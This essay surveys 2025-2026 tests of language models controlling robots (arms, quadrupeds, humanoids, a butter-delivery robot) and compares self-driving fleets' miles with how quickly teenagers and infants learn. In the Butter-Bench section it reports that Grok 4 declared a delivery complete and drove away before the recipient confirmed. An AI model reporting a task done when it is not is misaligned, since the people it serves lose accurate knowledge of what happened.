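- *Training a controller*: the model sets up a training run in which a small neural network learns by trial and error to control the robot.
- *Directing a trained policy*: the model steers a policy that already knows how to walk, or it accepts and corrects the arm movements that a vision-language-action model (VLA) proposes.

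No model ever got the humanoid to its feet from a collapsed position, whether by controlling it directly, writing a program or training a controller. The four-legged robot was easier. Three Claude models wrote programs that kept it balanced for nearly two seconds, though one of them, Opus 4.6, never got it up when the starting positions included lying on its back.

The arm tasks came from LIBERO. The models received camera images and directed the gripper's movements. They completed between 0 and 5.5 percent of the tasks, with Claude Mythos Preview achieving the best result, 11 successes in 200 attempts. Specialised policies do far better on LIBERO, but they have been trained on its tasks, whereas Berman and colleagues describe the models they tested as having no robotics training.

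A small tool let the model move a cursor over the gripper camera's image and look up what was at that point and how far away it was. This raised Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the tasks from 6 to 32 percent, a larger gain than the entire improvement from the oldest to the newest Claude model under direct control. Much of the apparent clumsiness was therefore trouble judging distance.

Pairing the models with a trained VLA called MolmoAct helped even more. Every model did far better than it had under direct control, but worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview too often overruled the VLA when leaving it alone would have worked. The researchers then created three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed by itself. The strongest models helped on these tasks, and Mythos Preview solved a significant share, although each model had only 36 attempts.

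When a separate policy handled the walking, models could steer the four-legged robot through simple simulated courses, but they were bad at keeping track of where they were. None completed a lap of the office corridors with the real robot. Opus 4.6 once steered the robot into a trash can it had judged to be safely to the left, and the robot dragged the can for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast steered towards its target's reflection in a glass door until someone stopped it.

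One test of learning required the model to plan a whole route from a map, with no camera to help it correct errors along the way. Mythos Preview did well on an L-shaped corridor after a single practice run. On a longer course, neither it nor Opus 4.7 succeeded even after 20 practice runs. The models had learned one route quickly without becoming better at planning routes in general.

### Why the simulator had to wait

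Direct control of a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second, or one every 12 milliseconds. Without extended reasoning, the models that Berman and colleagues tested took 2.5 to 5 seconds to produce each command, so the robot would fall before the first one arrived.

The researchers paused the simulator while the model worked out each command, so the results show what the models might do if they were 200 to 400 times faster. The researchers did not pause it for the arm, which is bolted down and won't fall over while it waits for a command.

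This is a fair test of whether a model knows which forces to apply, but a lenient test of balance, because balancing consists largely of reacting in time. The BEHAVIOR Challenge made a similar allowance when Astra did its 14 household tasks. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) ("Is the OpenAI of robotics OpenAI itself?") describes an attempt without a pause that lasted only five seconds, in which Astra had to control a four-legged robot's walk directly at 50 commands a second.

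### A humanoid that can play the piano

By November, language models were doing much better with a humanoid. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced AA-Robotics-Sim, a test on a simulated Unitree G1, the same type that no model in the Anthropic study could get to stand up. The model works as a coding agent that can write and run programs to control the robot. It gets five practice episodes at each task, keeps only the notes and code it has written, and then attempts the task in ten new scenes with a different room, lighting and layout.

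The ten tasks are playing a melody on a toy piano, making a chess move, adding on an abacus, carrying a box to a shelf, loading a dishwasher, loading a washing machine, fitting a part onto a cart, pouring water through a coffee dripper, watering plants and walking to a goal. GPT-6.2 Astra fully succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. With partial credit, Astra scored 71.0 out of 100.

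Astra's success varied widely by task. It succeeded in every piano, abacus and cart episode, and every model reached the goal in every walking episode. Those four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes. It succeeded in 21 of its 60 attempts at the other tasks. Together, the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and they got no laundry into the washing machine.

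The perfect walking results are probably weak evidence of the models' abilities. Even the weakest model never failed, so the robot could probably already walk with little help, and the model only had to choose where to go. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* describes such an arrangement, in which a fast controller moves the legs while the slower language model directs it.

The practice limit makes AA-Robotics-Sim a better test of physical adaptation than LIBERO or the BEHAVIOR Challenge. Five episodes leave little room for rehearsal, and the melody or chess problem changes each time. But nobody can say whether 61 successes is good until a person has tried the same controls, since someone who loads a dishwasher every evening might do badly at writing programs that make a robot do it.

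### Real arms, and doubts about "no robot training"

Tests on real robot arms show the same mix of strengths and weaknesses. In September, 机器之心 reported that GPT-6 Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in two of 20. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2 percent of the time on Ember-0, a set of 16 tasks for a real two-armed robot, up from 19.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) ("GPT-6.2 Astra deals embodied models another heavy blow"), the newer model tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

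Language models still fail at most harder jobs. 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero for physical handling in Robots' Last Exam, a test based on workplace jobs such as making milk tea and coffee. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), which ranks robot policies across many benchmarks, reports that the best language model finishes one in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks in RoboDojo, spending about 30 minutes and $115 for each task it completes. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 are now first and second in Playground's index, ahead of every model built specifically for robots.

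Playground also questions whether these are still general models with no robot training. A coding agent controls a robot by writing code, so models that are better at coding should be better with robots, and this was largely true for 21 language models. GPT-6.2 Astra, however, rated 382 points higher on Playground's index than its coding scores predicted, which means its odds of outscoring a rival were about nine times the predicted odds. Playground believes that the laboratories have been training their models for robot use, though it says public results cannot confirm this.

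Another possible explanation is that training in 3D modeling on a computer might improve a model's sense of space without involving a robot. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, recalls that people first tried the earlier GPT-6 Astra on robots because it had become so good at such modeling. If Playground is right, though, the late 2026 scores partly measure preparation, and Anthropic's July results are the better evidence of what a general model can do without it.

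### People using the same controls

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) is an older test that makes a cleaner comparison with people, although it covers only part of the problem. It used a small wheeled robot with no arm, to test a language model's decisions without the results depending on how well another program moved an arm. The model had to deliver butter to a person in another room, and it could tell the robot to drive, turn, take a photograph, go to a point on a map or send someone a message.

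Three people did the same tasks through a web page that gave them the same tools. They did not know the tasks or the building's layout beforehand. On average, they completed 95 percent of the tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the six models, completed 40 percent.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which bag holds the butter | 40% | 100% |
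| Notice that the recipient has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient confirms taking the butter | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 40% | 100% |
| Do the whole delivery | 40% | 100% |

Each model tried each task only five times, but the overall gap is too wide to be luck. No model detected that the recipient had moved. Grok 4 reported that the butter had arrived and drove back to its charger six seconds later. The route-planning scores may overstate the models' ability, because the models kept choosing points on the far side of walls and the robot sometimes drifted round the corner after enough failed attempts.

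Benjie Holson, who drew up the list of chores that Physical Intelligence attempted, used to doubt that language models were much use to robots. He told Scientific American that they could plan the steps for making tea, but "ordering the steps is the easy part" compared with picking up the teapot. Butter-Bench suggests that in 2025 language models also struggled with decisions that depended on what was happening in a real building. Extra training for robotics did not obviously help. Gemini ER 1.5, which Google had tuned for reasoning about physical settings, scored 27 percent.

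The models in Butter-Bench are more than a year old, and much stronger ones have replaced them. The design is still useful because people succeeded with the same controls, which rules out awkward controls as the explanation for the models' failures. Nobody can rule out that explanation for the dishes in AA-Robotics-Sim without a similar trial.

### Why the scores have no common scale

The best scores in these tests cannot be read as a trend, because each model controlled its robot in a different way. The October 2025 model scored 40 percent steering a wheeled robot with commands such as "go to this point". The July 2026 model scored 5.5 percent guiding a gripper movement by movement. The November 2026 model scored 61 percent writing programs for a humanoid after five practice episodes.

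Working out how much easier each set of controls is and correcting the scores would not solve this problem. A correction like that can change the gaps between models but not their order, and the order also changes with the controls. Mythos Preview was the best of the Anthropic study's models at controlling the arm directly, but it did worse than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 when it supervised a VLA on familiar tasks. GPT-5.4 was poor at a pinball-like game under most kinds of control, but it was the only model that consistently trained a competent controller for it.

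Simpler commands do not always make a robot easier for a language model to control, because a menu of preset motions may not include the right one. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes trials with a two-armed robot at the data company Toloka. When GPT-6 Astra chose the movements itself from camera pictures, it succeeded 90 percent of the time at picking out the right object. On an easier version, where it only had to select from a menu of preset motions, it succeeded 25 percent of the time.

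A language model's success at controlling a robot also depends on the feedback it receives. RoboColiseum, a simulated contest, gave four leading language models identical control software. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that when the organisers stopped telling the model how far each movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90 to 80 percent and the average time rose from 32.5 to 58 minutes. In the main ranking, Claude Opus 5.5 beat GPT-6 Astra by 76.28 to 75.99 percent, a margin far smaller than the effect of removing that feedback.

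Anthropic's study combines its results into a single score, on which Mythos Preview got 0.389 and the oldest model, Opus 4, got 0.115. The score is a reasonable summary of progress on a fixed set of tests, but it depends on how many tests of each kind the researchers included, so it doesn't measure physical ability in general.

### Who should get the credit

When a language model instructs a trained policy to pick up a cup and the policy does so, the language model's maker could present this as a physical skill of its model, even though the policy learned to grasp from demonstrations that the language model was not trained on. Definitions of AGI that set aside the quality of a robot's motors do not help much here, because the policy is software that has learned how to handle objects, and it is separate from both the motors and the language model.

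A tester can start by running each part without the other. These invented success rates follow the pattern that Berman and colleagues found with MolmoAct:

| Invented figures | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 5% | 5% |
| Trained policy alone | 90% | 0% |
| Both together | 70% | 30% |

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide credit for joint work. With two partners, each gets the average of what it adds alone and what it adds to the other. On the familiar tasks, the language model adds 5 points alone and lowers the policy's score by 20, so its credit is (5 − 20) / 2, or −7.5 points. The policy gets 77.5. On the new tasks, the language model gets (5 + 30) / 2, or 17.5 points, and the policy gets 12.5.

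On familiar tasks the language model hinders the policy, and a company that advertised the 70 percent as the language model's achievement would be misleading people. But the language model deserves more than half the credit for the new tasks, none of which the policy could do alone. The policy still deserves some credit because it did the grasping.

Someone buying a robot can reasonably ignore all this and judge the whole machine, as the coffee test does. Someone judging general intelligence, however, risks being misled by the "big switch statement" that Adams and colleagues warned about. A language model that picks the right one of 500 trained skills is working as a very good switch statement. It shows more ability when it completes a task that none of the skills covers, and Mythos Preview's successes on the three new arm tasks are a small example.

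### Deciding and practised movement

People divide the work in a similar way. Reflexes and practised movements keep them upright while they think about where they are going. Even a simple reaction takes about a fifth of a second, so someone who had to choose every muscle force consciously would fall over too. Making a language model set every joint force is therefore an odd test, since no person controls a body that way.

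Williams describes an early example from 2022, Google's SayCan, in which a language model broke the task of cleaning up a spill into fetching a rag and going to the spill, and other software moved the robot. A year later, Google trained the first vision-language-action model (VLA) on 130,000 robot demonstrations. GPT-6 Astra can also specify gripper positions itself, but it pauses for seconds at a time to reason. Roboticists disagree about what comes next. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich told Williams that one large model might handle both planning and movement well, while Zeyu Shen of Princeton thought Astra was too slow to respond to sudden changes.

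The comparison with people supports giving a language model some credit for what its controller does. We credit a pianist with being able to play even though her fingers run through a scale without conscious thought. But she trained those fingers herself, and on a piano with stiff keys she can slow down, pay attention to the touch and practise until it feels natural. A language model with a frozen policy can only change the commands it sends to that policy.

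Changing a model's instructions is sometimes enough to correct how it handles an object. In RoboColiseum, a model recognised a cooking pot but held it awkwardly until the testers told it to use the handles, after which it lifted the pot easily. Fitting a puzzle piece into its recess probably depends more on fine control than on the plan, and better instructions may not improve fine control.

A general model has the strongest claim to credit for a physical skill when it writes the program or trains the controller itself, roughly as a person drills a movement until it becomes automatic. In Anthropic's study, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4 trained the best controllers for legged robots when given four hours and a simulator, though none could make the humanoid stand up. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes a coding agent, CaP-Agent0, that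 started with only basic operations and matched or beat programs written by people on four of seven tasks.

*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.7 with teams of people who were not robotics experts. Working alone, Claude was about 20 times faster than the fastest team at the tasks that the teams had completed with a robot dog. Those tasks did not include the hardest part, making a new low-level controller, and Claude still had trouble getting the dog to move a beach ball precisely.

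## Learning to drive: a teenager's hours and a fleet's miles

A language model that controls a robot may get only a few practice episodes, and in several tests the simulator paused while the model computed its next action. Self-driving cars, by contrast, have to react in real time on public roads, and their makers have trained them for years. In Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used them to argue that machines learn far less efficiently than people. He pointed out that a teenager who has never driven needs only about 20 hours to learn. The best driving systems of the time needed millions or billions of labelled examples and millions of trial-and-error runs in virtual environments, and they still drove less reliably than people.

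LeCun repeated the argument at a summit in India in February 2026, saying that no car can yet learn to drive by itself from 20 hours of practice, "like a 17-year-old" (Gairola, 2026, *Yann LeCun Says LLMs Are 'Incredibly' Useful, But AI Still Can't Learn*).

His 2022 remark about reliability is out of date, at least in the cities where the robotaxi company Waymo operates. His point about learning speed is harder to judge, because it depends on how well the learner must drive and when the learning began.

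### Is 20 hours enough?

Judging by official figures, 20 hours looks low. Britain's driving agency has told learners to expect about 45 hours of professional lessons and 22 hours of private practice, or 67 hours in total. California requires drivers under 18 to complete 50 hours of supervised practice, plus six hours with an instructor. A legal minimum doesn't show how long people need, and some teenagers could probably pass the test after 20 hours. But even tripling LeCun's number makes little difference to a comparison with millions of hours.

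The difference in skill matters more. Newly licensed teenagers crash far more often per mile than experienced drivers, so it is misleading to compare their practice with all the driving behind a system that crashes less often than the average adult. A fairer comparison would use the amount of driving a machine needs to become as good as a newly licensed teenager, which total mileage does not show.

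### The driving records in late 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
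| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The company did this analysis itself and left freeways out of the human figures. It also raised the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 to 74 percent. An independent study of roughly 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

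The service is also well past the experimental stage. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September.

Tesla has far fewer driverless miles. Its robotaxis had driven 1 million unsupervised miles by early September, according to Dow (2026) in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*. They had driven close to 2 million by the end of that month, according to Su (苏, 2026) in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* ("Tesla speeds up its break with the 'old story', Musk responds on bringing FSD to China"). On December 2 Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether this total included supervised driving.

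Owners of ordinary Teslas have travelled much further with the company's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). In May 2026 Carscoops reported that they had passed 10 billion miles and that the software was still a Level 2 system, which requires the person in the driver's seat to pay full attention. In November Tesla gave a total of more than 27.5 billion kilometres (about 17 billion miles), according to 新浪汽车's *特斯拉：截至2026年11月，特斯拉辅助驾驶已陪伴全球车主行驶超275亿公里* (2026), but that total is for "driver assistance" and may include simpler features.

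Tesla's *Article 39* reports 40 to 69 percent fewer major collisions per mile when the company's cars use its supervised software than when people drive them themselves. But a person can take over from the software at any moment, so these figures measure the software and its supervisor together and can't be compared with Waymo's.

### Good drivers that do little else

Waymo's system is an excellent driver in the places it serves, but it is highly specialised. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes cars that combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The cars carry detailed street maps so the onboard computer can focus on what has changed. A separate program checks every planned path against physical laws and traffic rules, and another, the Critic, searches real and simulated trips for bad driving.

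Waymo does use some broader AI, such as models that combine images and language, which help the car interpret a police officer's hand signals at a crash. But the company selected and trained all of these parts for driving, and nothing in its account suggests that the system could load a dishwasher or drive a forklift. In this respect the system resembles Deep Blue, which engineers also prepared for one very difficult job.

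In 2019, Brooks wrote that an AGI with human-level abilities ought to be able to drive a car, but that a self-driving car "does not need to have general human level intelligence". He called driving a lower bound on AGI, and a very low one. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, expected driverless cars to spread over the next 30 to 50 years, so Brooks concluded that AGI must be at least that far away.

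That conclusion follows only if AGI has to be able to drive, which definitions that leave out physical skill don't require. Urmson's schedule was also a poor guide to when driverless taxis would arrive. Brooks set three conditions for a real driverless taxi service: no safety driver, paying passengers from the general public who choose where to go, and ordinary streets shared with human drivers. Waymo now meets all three. However, Brooks took Urmson to mean cars that can go anywhere, and Waymo still operates only within defined service areas. Its Las Vegas area covered only 24 square miles in October 2026.

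A reader of Brooks's post thought full autonomy would take an almost complete AGI unless governments modified the roads, but Brooks wasn't sure. Waymo's cars drive on ordinary roads within its service areas without AGI, so good driving alone is not evidence of general intelligence, just as recognising objects in photographs turned out not to be.

### Turning miles into hours

To compare a fleet with a teenager, suppose the cars average 25 miles an hour and the teenager practises for 30 hours, a round number between LeCun's figure and the official ones. A 16-year-old who has been awake for 15 hours a day has had 16 × 365 × 15, or 87,600, waking hours. The table uses both the round totals cited in the 2026 debate and the latest totals.

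| Fleet record | Hours at 25 mph | Multiple of 30 hours' practice | Multiple of 16 years awake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 200 million miles | 8 million | 270,000 | 90 |
| Waymo, 271 million miles | 10.9 million | 360,000 | 120 |
| Tesla (supervised), 10 billion miles | 400 million | 13 million | 4,600 |
| Tesla (assisted), 17 billion miles | 680 million | 23 million | 7,800 |

Counting the teenager's childhood as experience reduces Waymo's multiple by a factor of nearly 3,000. The assumed speed matters much less. For example, if Teslas average 50 miles an hour because owners often use the software on highways, the Tesla figures halve.

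The table does not measure training data, since a quiet hour on a familiar highway contains almost nothing new and a company has no need to train on all of it. Waymo also drove most of its miles after its cars could drive, because carrying passengers is its business. According to Kothari, the company took ten years to cover its first 10 million miles and one more year to cover the next 10 million. It opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020, when it had driven about 20 million miles. At 25 mph, that distance takes 800,000 hours, or about nine childhoods.

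Simulated driving, by contrast, raises the total. Waymo has used its Critic to examine tens of billions of simulated miles. If we assume 20 billion and count them as real miles, they add 800 million hours, or more than 9,000 childhoods.

Whether simulated miles should count is disputed. Engineers build a simulator from knowledge they already have, so driving in it may produce little new information about the world. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, thinks it should count anyway. His example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that trained on 40 million games against itself. Even if it could have learned the rules from 100 real games and imagined the rest, he would still consider the 40 million important to understanding how it learns. People can also rehearse in their heads, but he points out that they mostly stop taking in their surroundings while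 doing it, so rehearsal replaces experience rather than adding to it.

It is also unclear how many childhood hours should count, since a teenager spent most of them in classrooms, at meals or looking at screens. If only a tenth of them helped with driving, every figure in the last column would be ten times larger. Depending on what one counts, Waymo's total could equal anywhere from about nine childhoods to more than 90,000.

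### Childhood as training

A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong argued that most of the gap in learning speed comes from unfair comparisons. It described people as "fine-tuned on driving" during the 30 hours at the wheel, after nearly two decades of more general learning. Fine-tuning means giving a broadly trained model a little more training for a particular task. A teenager driving for the first time already knows that a child may run after a ball, and has probably watched other people drive for years.

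The essay's best evidence is a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues. They took a simple video game in which the player climbs ladders and avoids dangers, then changed how it looked, for example by drawing objects as plain blocks and covering the background with textures that hid which surfaces a player could use. When they hid the main clues together, people took more than 20 minutes to finish the game, up from under two. Most of the changes barely affected a learning program tested on a smaller version, because it had never used those clues. Players of the disguised game could still see, move and reason about space, so the experiment probably understates how much earlier experience helps people.

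In his 2022 account, LeCun says a teenager who has never driven on snow knows that it is slippery. He attributes this common sense to a *world model*, an internal model of how things behave that people build mainly by watching, and argues that machines lack a good one. The essay replies that both companies now train their cars in simulators that are themselves AI models trained on recorded driving. Something like the world model LeCun calls for is therefore already in use, but it has not produced a car that learns to drive in 20 hours.

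Some people count evolution as part of a driver's training, along with childhood, because natural selection had hundreds of millions of years to prepare the brain. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, answers that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. His figure of 3 gigabytes is generous, since three billion DNA letters with four possible values each come to about 0.75 gigabytes, less than a twentieth of the memory in a Tesla's driving computer. Evolution could still have supplied something compact, such as good learning rules or an innate curiosity, and that is the view of both Patel and the essay. But the detailed knowledge a driver uses must come mostly from the driver's own life.

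Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of practice with all of Waymo's data. He proposes a fairer comparison, in which a general learning algorithm first spends the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, then gets 30 hours in real cars with minimal instruction. He says that no known algorithm would then drive as well as a person. If one could, he argues, somebody would already have used it, since that would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

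This is the right comparison because it gives both learners similar preparation and the same practice. His inference from what companies have done is weaker. A model with a rich artificial childhood might be too expensive to train or too large to run in a car, and a company with a working robotaxi has little reason to start over. The essay's author makes the point about size but concedes that a few ideas are still missing, especially for learning continuously from new experience.

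The author then guesses that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, an existing game-learning program, would have about a 60 percent chance of learning to drive as well as a person from roughly two years of varied driving. This assumes over 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current hardware. Two years without a break is 17,520 hours, which is less than a childhood but nearly 600 times a teenager's practice. EfficientZero V2 beats the typical human score on a set of Atari games after about two hours of play. However, it does badly on some games that require long exploration with few rewards, and nobody has shown that it would learn to drive as quickly.

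GPT-6 Astra may be the closest thing so far to the learner Byrnes describes. It learned some household tasks in BEHAVIOR and new games in ARC-AGI-3 without retraining. But it was trained on far more text than any child reads, and the BEHAVIOR simulator paused while the model computed its next action. Byrnes's claim still stands for driving, where a car at 25 mph would travel 34 metres during a three-second delay.

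### Would a bigger model need less driving?

The LessWrong essay also cites small computers as a cause. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, if each uses four bits. The human brain has around 150 trillion connections between neurons. If one connection is worth one parameter, the brain is about 4,700 times larger, but that equivalence is little more than a guess, and much of the brain has nothing to do with driving.

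Larger models generally learn more from each example. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern calls this one of the most universal observations about how neural networks scale, though he also asks how far it continues. According to the essay, car companies have had to make up for small models with enormous amounts of driving.

But the model that does the learning doesn't have to run on the car's computer. Waymo uses large "teacher" models to train smaller "student" models that run in the car. A large teacher can learn efficiently from limited real driving and then produce as many worked examples as the student needs. The onboard computer therefore limits how well the car can drive more than how quickly the company's models can learn.

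Patel argues that size could not close the gap in any case. He relies on a formula from a 2022 study of language models known as Chinchilla, by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the amount of training data. *E* is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. A larger model reduces the middle term, and more data reduces the last one. Patel says an infinitely large model would need about a tenth of the data to do as well as a model that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing.

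His answer is roughly right. With the study's exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the best split of a budget between model size and data makes the size term β/α, or 0.82, times as large as the data term. An infinitely large model has no size term, so the data term can grow to 1.82 times its original value without raising the total error. This reduces the data needed by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected the exponents, and their values give a factor of about 7.

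Patel thinks people learn from thousands to millions of times less data than models do, and concludes that people must be on a different curve. The argument is strong for language, provided that the formula still holds for models far larger than any in the study. It is much weaker for driving.

The result depends heavily on the constants, and driving data need not have the same exponents as text. If both exponents were 0.1, the saving would be 2^10, or about 1,000. Patel says that other values would not change the nature of the result, and it is true that the saving would always be finite.

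The other reason is that Patel starts from a model of the best size for its budget, whereas the essay is about models that are too small. Suppose a car's model is small enough that its size term is three times its data term. With the exponents for text, removing the size limit would cut the data needed by a factor of 4^(1/0.28), or about 140, which happens to be close to the 120 childhoods in the table. The numbers are only illustrative, but the example shows that Patel's factor of ten does not apply to an undersized model.

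Patel also says that a teenager needs at least 1,000 to 10,000 times less data to learn to drive than Waymo and Tesla did, even counting the teenager's 16 years of physical experience. The table supports him if we count all of Tesla's miles and Waymo's simulated miles. Waymo's real miles come to only 120 childhoods, which is below his range.

### Blind and deaf people

Byrnes thinks people born blind, and people who are both deaf and blind, are about as intelligent and competent as anyone else, except where the missing sense is directly relevant. He estimates from memory that more than 99 percent of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual. If teenagers learned quickly because of a childhood rich in sensory experience, one might expect people without sight to learn slowly in general. Patel makes the same argument and adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer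 words than hearing people. Gwern is more cautious, saying that deaf and blind people do much worse on language tasks but often have normal *fluid intelligence*, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

This is good evidence against explaining human learning by the quantity of sensory data. The LessWrong essay estimates that by age 12 a child's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as a leading collection of training text contains. If a person can reason normally while missing nearly all of that information, the amount can't be what makes people intelligent. Gwern suggests the amount might matter so little because most of what we see is repetitive, like the view of a room from a desk.

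But the argument doesn't show that experience is unimportant. A blind child still spends years moving around, handling objects and talking to people, and gets constant feedback. Touch carries much less data than vision, but a child can choose what to touch next.

Driving is also the kind of exception that Byrnes allows for. Blind people cannot drive, although deaf people can. A better test case would be someone blind from birth who gained sight at 16. People who gain sight late often have lasting trouble interpreting what they see, so such a learner would probably need far more than 30 hours of instruction. Years of seeing are almost certainly part of why teenagers learn to drive so quickly.

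### One learner and many copies

Slow learning may not matter much to a company, because it only has to happen once. Waymo can install the same software in every new car, while each teenager has to learn separately. A million teenagers who practise for 30 hours each spend 30 million hours learning to drive, nearly three times the 10.9 million hours that Waymo's cars have driven. If Waymo had 360,000 cars, its total would be 30 hours per car. Tesla had 1.74 million active subscriptions to its supervised software in the third quarter of 2026, according to Su, so its 680 million hours come to about 390 per subscription.

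Both sides of the dispute accept this reply. The LessWrong essay says that even if machines always need 100 times as much data as people, they could automate jobs quickly, because running another copy can cost much less than a salary. Patel makes the same point about office work, where a company can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions. People keep an advantage where the work changes faster than a company can retrain its model, or where there is too little work to pay for the training.

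Copying a skill to more cars reduces the training needed per car, but it doesn't make the system adaptable, because all the copies have the same gaps. If none of them has learned to drive on snow, a thousand cars will be no better at it than one, although all of them can benefit once the company has trained a single model to do it. Chollet's measure counts how much practice each new skill takes, so the number of copies doesn't affect the result.

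Waymo's expansion could provide some evidence about how well AI adapts. In October 2026, Waymo opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, 2026). Patel complains that a trained AI still needs huge amounts of data for each new skill, while an educated person can pick up a new programming language without a hundred professors. Adapting to a new city is a modest version of the same problem. If Waymo published how many miles it drove in each city before the first driverless ride, and how much mapping and engineering it needed, outsiders could see whether each new city takes less preparation than the last.

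### A car, a forklift and a boat

A stronger test would have the system operate vehicles its makers had not prepared it for. A car, a forklift and a small boat would make a good set, because habits from one cause mistakes in another. A car steers with its front wheels, but most forklifts steer with the rear ones, so the back swings outward in a turn. A boat has no brakes, and the wind pushes it sideways as the pilot lines it up with the dock.

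The tasks could be as simple as parking the car, moving a pallet onto a shelf and bringing the boat alongside a jetty. The candidate would get 20 minutes of instruction, including one demonstration, and then two hours of practice on each vehicle. During that time, no engineer could change the software and no remote operator could help. Otherwise the test would measure how quickly the company's staff learn. The system would also have to control the vehicles in real time.

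Organisers would have to draw the vehicles from a long list, which might include an excavator and a tractor with a trailer, and keep the choice secret until the day of the test. If they announced the three in advance, a company could train a policy for each and add a program to choose among them. Even with a secret draw, Waymo would already know how to drive the car, so its results on the forklift and the boat would be much more informative.

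A robot in the driver's seat would need dexterity as well as good judgement. To avoid testing dexterity, organisers could connect the system electronically to the steering and throttle and give it the same views a human driver has. The test would take place on a closed site, with an instructor who could press a stop button to keep everyone safe. Each press would count as a failed attempt.

The test would also need a human comparison group, ideally 30 or more adults who can drive a car but have never handled a forklift or a boat. Organisers would record how everyone did on the first attempt and after each half hour, and publish the system's earlier training beside its scores. If most of the people still can't dock the boat after two hours, the task is too hard for the time allowed, and a machine's failure at it would not show that the machine learns more slowly than people.

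## Learning to walk and to operate a robot arm

Psychologists have measured how much practice goes into learning to walk as an infant. Some robots have learned to walk in 20 minutes of elapsed time. Whether they learn faster than infants depends on what one counts, and the same problem arises with robots that handle objects.

### A million steps

Researchers used to study infant walking mostly by coaxing infants along a straight path in a laboratory. Adolph, Cole and colleagues (2012), in *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, instead recorded infants playing freely. They filmed 151 infants aged 11 to 19 months (Jarrett, 2012, *Why do toddlers bother learning to walk?*) and counted their steps and falls. They filmed most of the infants in a laboratory playroom and 15 at home (Daily Mail, *Mini marathons*). Those aged 12 to 19 months averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour.

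Infants who are new to walking walk less and fall more than experienced walkers. *The Costs and Benefits of Development* (Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda, 2014) reports that 12-month-olds who had just started walking took 1,456 steps and fell 32 times an hour. Experienced crawlers of the same age fell only 17 times an hour, but covered a third of the distance. The new walkers fell about once every nine metres and the crawlers about once every six, so an infant loses less by giving up crawling than it seems from the falls per hour.

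These rates allow a rough estimate of the practice in the first three months of walking. Suppose an infant is as active as those in the study for six hours a day, which is about half of a toddler's waking day. Suppose also that the rate rises steadily from 1,456 to 2,368 steps an hour, for an average of 1,912. Over 90 days, that makes:

1,912 steps × 6 hours × 90 days ≈ 1.03 million steps

If falls drop steadily from 32 to 17 an hour, the infant also falls about 13,000 times.

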